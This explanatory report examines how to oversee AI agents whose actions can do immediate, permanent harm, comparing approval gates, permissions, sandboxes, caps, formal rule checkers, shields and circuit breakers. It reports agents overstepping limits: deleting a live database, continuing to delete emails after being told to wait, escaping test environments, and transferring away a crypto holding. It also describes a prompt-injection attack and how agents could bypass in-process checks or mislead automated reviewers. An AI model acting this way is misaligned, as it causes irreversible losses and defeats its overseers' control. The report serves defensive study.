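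Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, observing what it is doing, controlling it, and intervening in time. An approval prompt gives the user a moment to intervene, but the user often doesn't know enough about the system, or see enough of what it is doing, to use that moment well. They warn that such users become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

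One response is to have the user approve a description of the finished result before the agent writes any code, as some programming tools do. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with such questions. But the plan at PocketOS would have described a routine job in a test environment, so nobody reading it would have learned that the agent was going to delete the live database.

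Another response is to keep checking actions one at a time but judge each against everything that led up to it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, and using it to block actions cut the share of runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The monitor needs a clear statement of what the user has forbidden, such as "summary totals only". Huang accepts that many requests lack such a statement and says that the user has then granted a licence instead of defining a task.

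The criticism holds for harm that builds up over many steps. It applies less to the leaked email, where one action does all the damage and a reviewer can prevent it by reading that email.

A condition that the user writes into the instructions is weaker than any of these arrangements. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. No software enforced this condition, and the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ended the program.

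### High-stakes use and the law

Neither company recommends its automated gate as the only protection for the most serious actions. Anthropic's first account of auto mode said that the feature was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully. The August announcement still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review offers no guarantees and that their testers had found ways to mislead it. It isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model might make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

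Anthropic's advice is hard to reconcile with its own study, in which people stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Plaut and colleagues' proofs about asking a mentor offer little reassurance either, because the results depend on the mentor's judgement. The advice makes more sense if careful review differs from what the testers did. For example, a company could send its reviewers only a handful of irreversible actions, show them the consequences and give them time to check independent records. The volunteers who saw the consequences refused about three-quarters of the unsafe requests, though half of their requests were unsafe. Nobody has yet tested reviewers who see few requests, have good information and meet a dangerous one only once or twice a year.

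European law puts weight on human oversight without saying much about approval. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
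- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action before it runs. Someone with the power to disregard an output can block harm, but reversing an output helps only to the extent that the damage can be repaired. Huang objects that the article never says whether people should oversee single operations or outcomes, so a provider could point to a long record of approved commands as evidence of oversight.

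The article requires approval before action for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may make exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. As with payments, the confirmations need to be separate because a second person who merely sees that the first has agreed adds little.

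These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for another. The first group includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The second consists of AI systems that are products already covered by EU safety law, or safety components of such products. An agent that answers billing complaints or writes code would probably fall into neither group. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

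## Permissions, sandboxes and enforced limits

Every approval gate relies on a person or system judging an action correctly just before it runs. An enforced limit removes the need for that judgement. If the billing agent's login can open only the complaining customer's account, the agent can't leak another customer's details from the database, however badly it or its reviewer judges the situation. People still have to use judgement, but earlier, when they set the limit.

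### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If Crane's token had covered only web domains, the request to delete the database would have failed, whatever the agent had guessed about the test environment.

Companies already apply the principle to staff, for example by giving them keys only to their own offices. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that the principle is easier to apply to agents. A manager can't easily predict what access an employee will need, because the employee does many different jobs in a week. But a company can start a separate copy of an agent for each task. For each complaint, the billing agent could receive a new login that gives access to one account and expires when the complaint is closed.

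A sandbox applies the same idea to the agent's whole environment. Some coding agents do each job in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. A user who dislikes the result can delete the machine and start again. One essay is by a Claude Code user who had tired of approval prompts and given the tool blanket permission to run many common commands. The user found it more useful to limit what the tool could reach, but the essay contains no measurements.

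A reader commenting below the essay objects that a sandbox works only if the agent isn't capable enough to break out. The OpenAI models that escaped from their test environments in 2026 support the objection. It is therefore safer to also keep passwords and customer data out of the sandbox, so that an escaped agent has less to use.

Useful work also has to leave the sandbox eventually. A programmer can test code inside one, but the billing agent can't answer a customer from a computer with no outside connection.

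### Spending caps and rate limits

Some tasks need a dangerous permission. The billing agent has to be able to issue refunds, but the company can limit how much it pays out. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. A program keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a new payment only if

amount already paid today + new payment ≤ cap

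If the daily cap is £200 and the agent has already refunded £150 that day, it can refund at most £50 more. The date has to come from a clock the agent can't change, because otherwise it could reset its total by moving the date forward.

An agent with this cap could still pay £200 each to 1,000 people in a day, a total of £200,000, so the company also needs a cap on the total.

Rate limits give people more time to respond. The script that destroyed 48,218 project files made 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. At 100 deletions a minute, it would have removed about 170 files in that time and needed more than nine hours to finish. But the harmless job the developer wanted, clearing 7,332 files from the old mirror, would have taken 73 minutes. A rate limit would not have helped at PocketOS, because the agent needed only one request.

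Ray also identifies which rules a program can enforce if it has to decide before each action, can't undo an action, and must never interfere with an agent that is obeying the rules. Every violation of such a rule must occur at a definite step, and the program must be able to keep track of the facts it needs to recognise that step. The spending cap qualifies, because one particular payment takes the total over the limit. So does a rule that the agent sends nothing after the user withdraws permission.

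A program that can only allow or refuse each action can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The agent hasn't broken the rule when it asks to pay, because the confirmation may still come. If the program allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the program can't get the money back, but if it refuses, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm. Software that could hold the payment until the confirmation was ready could enforce the rule, which is one reason to hold an action's effects before releasing them.

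Ray's result also assumes that the program has correct answers to any factual questions in the rules. It can add up payments exactly, but to enforce a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, it has to recognise personal information. If it uses a classifier for this, the classifier's mistakes can lead it to block a permitted email or allow a banned one.

### One request through a rule checker

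A separate enforcement program can check each tool call against rules more complicated than simple caps and permissions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, built using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In the paper's main example, a shop's agent is exchanging an item for a more expensive one, and the data it reads contains a hostile instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card.

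1. The agent requests the exchange, and the program intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's system.
2. The program collects facts from the shop's database and its own record of earlier events. It doesn't accept the text of the note as evidence, so the note can't establish that the customer has agreed.
3. It applies the rules. The customer hasn't confirmed this exchange and the gift card isn't on their account, so it refuses the call.
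4. It tells the agent which rules failed and suggests asking the customer to confirm.
5. The customer confirms a corrected exchange on a screen the agent doesn't control. The confirmation covers only that exchange and works only once.
6. The agent repeats the request. The program allows it and records it before it runs, so the agent can't repeat it while the result is still unknown.

The program has three kinds of rule: permits (p), requirements (r) and prohibitions (f). It allows a call exactly when

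(p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and no rule produced an error

At least one permit must apply, so anything the rules don't mention is refused by default. Under the last condition, missing data also leads to a refusal.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. They also tested the program with five small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service. Without the program, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of about 1,390 conversations, and with it they carried out none. Task success was 72.7 per cent without the program and 70.9 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program refused calls without explaining why, success fell to 68.9 per cent.

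### Closing the other routes

A checker protects only the routes it covers. PocketOS would still have lost its database even if it had checked every command the agent sent through its database software, because the agent sent the deletion request directly to Railway. LEANGUARD checks tool calls but not what the agent writes in its replies. In its customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did their harm through the reply succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.0 per cent without LEANGUARD.

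Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, argue that many existing checks are also within the agent's reach, because they run as part of the same program as the agent. An agent that can run code there may be able to replace the check or just not call it. They set four requirements for an enforcement program:

- It runs as a separate process whose code, settings and stored data the agent can't change.
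- It sits on the only path to any action that matters.
- If it fails or can't be reached, the action doesn't happen. The agent won't even start without it.
- Every permitted action goes into a signed log that outsiders can check, using a key the enforcement program doesn't hold.

Their company, ARYA Labs, built a program to meet these requirements and tested it on a copy of a system that modifies its own code. An adversary made 1,000 attempts to change the system. The program blocked all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296. When the operators turned on a kill switch, it blocked another 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones. In separate tests, none of 6,240 authorization requests resulted in a bypass.

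By the 3/n rule, 704 refusals without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.4 per cent. But this bound applies only to attempts of the same kind, and a real attacker would look for a different kind. Dobrin and Chmiel say they haven't yet commissioned an outside red team. They also assumed the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the component that holds the policy. They proved mathematically that one small function, which decides whether to refuse requests after a connection failure, behaves correctly for every input. For most of the rest, including policy evaluation, they rely on testing.

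### Shielding

Checking each action against the current rules is not always enough, because an allowed action can lead to a position where every later choice breaks a rule. Suppose a company has £1,000 in its account, with £900 in rent going out tomorrow and no money due in. A £200 payment today doesn't overdraw the account, but it makes an overdraft tomorrow unavoidable.

Shielding deals with this by planning ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed it for agents that learn by trial and error. A shield needs a model of the environment and a set F of states that satisfy the safety rule. Let T(s, a) be all the states that, according to the model, could follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The shield's designers compute W, the largest part of F in which every state s has at least one action a with

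T(s, a) ⊆ W

From any state in W, the agent can take at least one action that keeps it in W, whatever the environment does next. The shield allows all such actions and no others. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

The worked example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

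Suppose the tank contains 94 litres, which is a safe level, and the agent wants to open the valve. Up to 6 litres could flow in before the agent can close the valve again, and possibly none would flow out, so the level could reach 100. The shield therefore doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. A rule that checked only the current level would detect the problem when it was too late to close the valve.

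The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real tank might do, though the model can be rough. If the pipe can actually deliver 3 litres a second, the shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the level can reach 102. Engineers can measure a pipe, but a company's computer system is harder to model because it contains forgotten tokens and links between folders, and its customers are harder still.

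*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts shielding to language-model agents that follow company manuals. In its example, an agent must check the distance before booking travel and can't book a flight for a journey under 500 kilometres. It can book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seats are available. The shield tracks what has happened so far, blocks calls that would break the manual or make a later breach unavoidable, and suggests a next step. The suggestions matter because agents that received only a refusal often kept repeating the blocked call.

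Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts. On airline tasks, the shield raised that share from 34 to 61 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. On retail tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 23 to 26 per cent, which could easily be chance. An agent can also fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by not finishing it.

### When nobody knows the right model

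If several models of the environment are plausible, a company could use the most pessimistic one, for example when the billing agent wants to pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when this approach gives a reliable bound on the probability of harm.

| Theory | Probability, given the evidence | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
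|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 70% | 0.1% |
| The supplier mistyped the new details | 27% | 1% |
| A fraudster sent the new details | 3% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is about 3 per cent, so the payment goes ahead if the company accepts anything under 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible, which here is 90 per cent, so the program blocks the payment.

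For a given number α, a theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. Let δ be the risk the company accepts that the guarantee fails. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's probability before any evidence, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from any plausible theory.

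If the three theories started out equally probable and the company wants 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017, which keeps the fraud theory in the set. If α is 0.05, the fraud theory drops out and the highest estimate falls to 1 per cent, but the company can then claim only less than 85 per cent confidence.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a high α, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. The acceptable risk per action also mattered, because the risks accumulated over runs of up to 25 actions.

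The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If nobody had thought of fraud, the highest estimate in the example would have been 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems, including how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories and how to keep an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

### Getting the rules right

Even a perfect model and a checker on every route can't block a mistake that the rules don't cover. For example, a rule might allow the billing agent to email only the address on the customer's account. The program can enforce this rule without error, and the agent can still send the right customer someone else's details.

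Sankar and colleagues' results show that a system can enforce its rules without having the right ones. They counted zero forbidden calls, but this count covered only calls that the formal rules forbade. An AI judge that read the benchmark's full written policy still found violations in 6.5 per cent of conversations, down from 9.7 per cent without the program. When they examined these cases, Sankar and colleagues found that the judge had sometimes ignored evidence, but they also found requirements missing from the formal rules and false records of customers' consent.

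People usually write manuals in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into formal rules. Anand and colleagues used an AI model for the translation. A second model wrote examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, software checked whether the rules agreed with the examples, and a third model resolved disagreements. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence of a good translation but doesn't prove that the rules capture every requirement. The first two models could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Weaker models also produced worse translations.

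### Prohibitions or a test of reversibility

A list of prohibitions covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Nobody at PocketOS had forbidden using a domain token to delete a storage volume. A more general rule, based on whether people could undo an action, might catch dangers nobody had listed.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether an agent's action can be reversed before allowing it. When an agent wants to change a flight, the program reads the current booking and looks in a hand-written catalogue for an action that would reverse the change. It scores the reversal from 0 to 1 and blocks the change if the score is below 0.80. If the catalogue's author is 95 per cent confident that rebooking the old flight works, and gives the lost fee a weight of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.86. With a weight of 0.25 it would be about 0.71.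 If a reversal takes several steps, the lowest score counts. Actions with effects on the outside world, such as sending an email, score zero.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average reward for completing tasks rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the average reward for the open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. In those retail tasks, the program mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have wanted.

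Even the airline gains are weak evidence that judging reversibility helps. In a further test on one model, a version that blocked nearly every change to a booking gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program. The benefit may have come only from preventing a weak agent from making changes. The study didn't measure how much harm the program prevented, so it doesn't show whether this approach is safer than a list of prohibitions.

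Reversibility is also the wrong test for some harms. Refusing refunds to customers because of their ethnicity is wrong even if the company can pay them a week later, so the company needs to prohibit it outright. Many irreversible actions, such as answering a customer, are the purpose of the job. The test seems more useful for deciding which actions need approval than which to refuse. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user for consent, but they couldn't verify its results. An approval test would still depend on somebody labelling actions correctly, and the catalogue would have to include the link that leads from a disposable copy to the only original.

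### What tight limits cost

Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD against attempts to turn agents against their users. In these tests, the agents could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything.

| | Without LEANGUARD | With LEANGUARD, read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
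| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Harmless telecom tasks completed | about 75% | about 75% |

The limit stopped most attacks, but it also stopped about three-quarters of the harmless work that the agents could otherwise do. In telecom it did not reduce harmless work, because those tasks rarely required a change, and direct attacks still fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. An agent that answers questions can therefore work normally under a limit that would be impractical for one that books travel.

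*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a recurring trade-off and suggests rules that tighten when the system is uncertain or detects a possible attack. Such rules could preserve more of the useful work, but the protection again depends on a judgement, because something has to recognise the attack in time.

People who can't get their work done are likely to loosen the limits. The essay's author did this with approval prompts, as did many Claude Code users. None of these studies measured how often people do the same with permissions and sandboxes, but the temptation is similar, and the result may be worse. A user who approves one bad command allows one action. But if one complaint involves two accounts and an administrator responds by giving the billing agent access to every account, the protection is gone for all later complaints too. The administrator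 could instead give the agent access to the second account only until that complaint is closed.

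## Which methods still work where harm is immediate and permanent

Tight limits prevent some useful work, so a company has to decide where that loss is justified. The correction-window test can guide that decision because the time available for repair differs greatly between kinds of work. People in some fields were working with fast automation long before AI agents existed.

### Automated trading

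On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a fault in its order-routing software, which was ordinary automation with no AI agent involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server no longer registered when orders had been filled, so it kept sending them. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

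Senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool could not stop orders, raised no automatic alerts and did not show what the limits were. The account where the positions collected had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these had built up at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, so an enforced limit could have stopped the orders before staff had time to react.

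Knight couldn't undo the trades. It could only compensate for them by closing the positions at whatever price the market offered.

Knight had time to prevent the loss. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails naming the faulty function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to send unwanted orders too. A rollback chosen under pressure can therefore add to the harm.

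A more recent case, also without an AI agent, shows how enforced limits and warnings work against the same mistake. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened to the order.

| What stopped the sale | Amount |
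|---|---|
| Limits in the order system that the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions while the shares were being sold | $163 billion |
| The trader's own cancellation, after 14 minutes | about $25 billion |
| Nothing | $1.4 billion |

The trader also saw a pop-up with 711 messages, only the first 18 lines of which were visible without scrolling, and overrode every warning that could be overridden. Another pop-up showed the total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The team responsible for independent monitoring emailed about the problem roughly 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Citigroup lost $48 million. The warnings stopped none of the order, whereas the limits stopped most of it, even though one was set as high as $2 billion per item.

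Stock exchanges also have limits that cover the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, a "circuit breaker" normally halts US share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The halt comes too late to help people who have already sold at a low price, but it blocks the trades that would have followed immediately and gives everybody time to think.

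The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's own regulator and advisers from trading firms, so it was partly judging its own rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of detailed trading data, found mixed effects but concluded that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market. Prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but people also bought more of the worst-hit shares.

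A circuit breaker works by interrupting a series of trades, so it can't prevent a loss that happens in a single transfer. In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde made one transfer that gave a stranger on social media its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth $441,000 according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Such transfers are final unless the recipient chooses to return the money.

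The agent's owner, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traced the mistake to a crash. The agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens and gave them away. After the crash, it started a new session with no record of the 52 million tokens already in its wallet. It bought about $300 worth, checked the balance, treated the whole amount as its new purchase and sent it all.

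*Revisable by Design* treats an agent's context as always reversible, because people can truncate it, and the outside world as only partly reversible. That may be true, but in this case losing context caused the harm. The agent no longer had its holdings in context but could still give them away. A $1,000 cap on each transfer would have blocked the mistake without anyone having to understand the fault.

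Regulators are considering similar limits for AI traders. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed them in the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a human to check everything agents do, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. In a passage that the law firm Burges Salmon quotes, Breeden asks whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models.

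### Robots and medical treatment

A robot can leave even less time to intervene. If its arm moves at one metre a second towards a hand 30 centimetres away, it hits the hand in 0.3 seconds, before a supervisor could react. Chan and colleagues, who otherwise favour building ways to undo agents' actions, accept that nobody can undo physical harm from a robot. They suggest preventing such actions or paying compensation. They argue from principle and report no test results, but the timing alone rules out most other methods. Limits on speed, force and reach have to be in place before the arm moves.

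Laboratory robots can also do permanent harm that people may have hours to prevent. Suppose an agent plans an experiment on the only remaining sample from a patient, and the robot will add the wrong chemical in step 40. That would destroy the sample immediately, but a scientist can read the plan the day before, and the robot can practise all 40 steps with water.

In medicine, the time available to correct a mistake depends on the treatment. A drug can't be taken back once it enters a patient's blood, but some drugs have an antidote. Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose if someone gives it within minutes, before lack of oxygen damages the brain. Many hospital pumps that deliver drugs therefore have a soft limit, which a nurse can override, and a hard limit, which the nurse can't. Citigroup's experience suggests that the hard limit is more dependable. These pumps are older devices with fixed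 rules, but an AI agent that chose doses could work inside the same limits. A dose that is safe for most patients can still be wrong for one with failing kidneys.

### Leaked secrets

Backups don't help with a leak, but a leak doesn't always cause harm immediately. If the billing agent sends a stranger a password, the company can prevent harm by changing it before anyone uses it. If the agent sends a stranger a customer's diagnosis, the harm is done once the stranger reads it. A monitor with a given delay could therefore be adequate for the password but useless for the diagnosis.

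A leak can also look like an action that changes nothing, such as fetching a web page. To fetch the page, an agent sends a request to another computer, and the address in that request can contain private data. Waghmare and Sufi's gate is designed to account for this. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks.

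Waghmare and Sufi could tie the harm to a particular action in 29 successful attacks. A simple rule that asks for approval before any change would have paused 18 of these actions, and their gate would have paused all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each. The gate's improvement depends entirely on treating web requests as possible leaks. The comparison leaves out another 18 successful attacks that they couldn't tie to one action, and because the runs were recordings, nobody knows whether a person would have refused approval.

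### Sentinel-RL, a design for security response

When an attacker is inside a company's network, doing nothing can also lead to permanent harm. The attacker uses stolen passwords to move between machines and may copy data at any moment. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) describe an agent that helps a security team respond, and they sort its possible actions into three tiers.

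| Tier | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Searching logs, querying security software | The agent alone |
| 2. Reversible containment | Quarantining an inbox | The agent, once a second AI has checked its evidence |
| 3. High-stakes or irreversible steps | Disconnecting a machine, shutting part of the network | A person |

Suppose a computer attempts 25 logins within ten seconds. The software raises an alert and maps the machines that have recently connected to that computer. A trained model chooses what to investigate and needs evidence from at least two sources before reaching a conclusion. A language model writes an explanation for the security staff. The software must also supply a script to reverse each action it proposes. The design includes a simulated copy of the network, where the software tries the action first to check whether it would, for example, cut off a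 server that everyone else needs.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested the detection part on records from a real network in which a red team had staged attacks. On eight days of data not used in training, 91 per cent of the events the model flagged were real attacks, and it found 87 per cent of the attacks. The median time from the first warning to a recommendation on the screen was 6.3 seconds. Writing the explanation took 3.8 of those seconds, so an automatic response that didn't wait for it could start after about 2.5 seconds.

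The 6.3 seconds do not include the time a person takes to decide. If the person on duty needs ten minutes to read and approve the recommendation, that accounts for almost the whole delay. The paper contradicts itself about which actions need approval. Its description of the tiers lets the agent carry out reversible containment automatically, but other passages require a person to approve any change. A company building the system would have to choose between these two versions, which would give an attacker very different amounts of time.

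The tests also covered only detection, not whether containment stopped an attacker, whether the reversal scripts worked, or what happened if an action was in the wrong tier.

### An action in the wrong class

Sentinel-RL's tiers protect people only if somebody has sorted the actions correctly. If an irreversible action has the label "reversible", it never reaches the person who could have refused it. Let m be the share of dangerous irreversible actions with the wrong label, and f the share that the gate misses among those it does check. The share that gets through is

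m + (1 − m) × f

If 5 per cent are mislabelled and the gate misses 17 per cent of the rest, about 21 per cent get through. If the company replaces the gate with one that misses only 1 per cent, about 6 per cent still get through. A better gate can't reduce the share that gets through below m, the share mislabelled.

Wrong labels are probably common, since Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings often differed from toolmakers' hints. If a company relied on the hints, 20 tools would run without the approval that the ratings call for, including 14 rated irreversible. Another 41 would require approval that the ratings don't call for. The ratings could be wrong too, but relying on the toolmakers' judgement alone would be a large risk.

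Sometimes an action can't be labelled simply reversible or irreversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues count cutting off a user's live session as reversible because the user can log in again, but the user may lose unsaved writing. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them, text in plain text boxes was still there in Chromium and Firefox but gone in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Whether the agent's action is reversible can therefore depend on the user's browser.

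Reversible actions can also cause harm. An administrator can unlock an account in seconds, but if the account belongs to a doctor on night duty, a patient may suffer while it is locked. Waghmare and Sufi require approval for every change to people's access. Under their scheme, a person would probably have to approve quarantining an inbox, which Sentinel-RL's agent is allowed to do alone.

An early mistake in classification can also cause problems later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should decline to act, points out that one irreversible step early in a job can leave fewer ways to correct mistakes during the rest of it. If a security agent wipes an infected machine before anyone has copied its memory, investigators may never learn which other machines the attacker reached.

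Besides treating unknown actions as irreversible, a company can cap how many actions labeled reversible an agent may take alone, say five quarantined inboxes an hour. If the label is wrong, five people lose their email instead of 5,000. The company can also schedule practice runs of each reversal script to catch wrong labels before an emergency.

### The methods compared

The table sorts the methods by what they can do about harm that is both immediate and permanent. "Alone" means a method could be enough without the others, and "support" means it lowers the risk but needs another method to block the harm.

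| Method | What it assumes | Can it stop a single action? | Typical delay | Main failure | Use when harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Future failures resemble past ones | No | Hours to months | Unfamiliar situations, misleading ratings | Support |
| Audit before release | Tests resemble real use, and someone can veto | No, only the whole release | Days or weeks, before use | Rare failures don't appear in tests | Support |
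| Audit of records | Someone acts on the findings | No | Weeks | Too late for those already harmed | Support, for later cases |
| Monitor that reads finished runs | Harm develops slowly | No | Half an hour or more | Too late for fast harm | Support, for later cases |
| Monitor that can interrupt | Warning signs come before the harmful step | Sometimes | Seconds to minutes | One sudden command gives no warning | Support |
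| Rollback | A full copy exists, and no outsider is affected | No | Seconds to days | No usable copy, or effects outside the system | No help |
| Compensation | Something of equal value exists | No | Hours to months | Some losses have no equivalent | No help, though it may ease the loss |
| Holding effects in a queue | The effect can wait | Yes | Seconds to hours | Nobody checks the queue | Support |
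| Approval by a person | The reviewer is informed and attentive | Yes | Under a minute to read, plus any wait | Approval out of habit | Support |
| Approval by a program | The danger is visible in what the program reads | Yes | Seconds | Ambiguous requests, shared blind spots | Support |
| Permissions, sandboxes and caps | The limit covers every route | Yes | Almost none | A forgotten route or an over-wide permission | Alone, for harm the limit rules out |
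| Rule checkers and shields | The rules and the model of the environment are right | Yes | Almost none | A missing rule | Alone, for harm the rules fully describe |
| Circuit breakers and kill switches | Harm builds up over many actions | Only later ones | Until a threshold or a decision | The first action does all the harm | Support |
| Liability | Victims can trace the harm, and the company can pay | No | Months or years | The loss exceeds the company's assets | Support |

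Approval gates are only "support" because their measured error rates are too high to rely on a gate alone when one miss would be a disaster.

Almost by definition, only the blocking methods in the table can protect someone from a particular action whose harm is permanent. But relying on those methods alone is much too simple an approach to overseeing agents. Blocking can itself do permanent harm, and methods that can't stop any single action still affect how many dangerous actions reach a gate and how good the gate's rules are.

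Training is the clearest example of such a method, because it reduces the number of dangerous actions a gate has to catch. Suppose a gate misses 17 of 100 dangerous attempts a year, and retraining cuts the attempts to 20. Even if the remaining attempts were harder to recognise and the gate missed 40 per cent of them, eight would get through instead of 17. But human reviewers who almost never see a dangerous request may become less alert, so a company with a well-trained agent has more reason to test them by planting dangerous requests.

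### When blocking does the harm

A person whose heart has stopped can suffer brain damage within minutes, so public defibrillators, another piece of older automation, don't require a doctor to approve each shock. The machine analyses the heart's rhythm and permits a shock only if it detects one that a shock can treat. This prevents shocks to people who don't need them, without delaying treatment. Where delay can kill, an immediate, fixed limit is a much better way to block mistakes than waiting for approval.

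In security response, the choice between acting and waiting depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a proposed containment is a mistake, H the harm it does in that case, and B the harm from waiting for approval if the attack is real. On average, the agent should act first when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

If p is 9 per cent, in line with Sentinel-RL's false alarms, and ten minutes' delay during a real attack costs £5,000 on average, the right-hand side is £4,550. If the agent wants to disconnect an ordinary laptop, and a mistake would cost £500 in lost work, the left-hand side is £45 and it should go ahead. If it wants to disconnect a hospital's patient records, and a mistake would cost £1 million, the left-hand side is £90,000 and it should wait. Both can be reconnected in the same way, so a rule based only on reversibility would have treated them alike.

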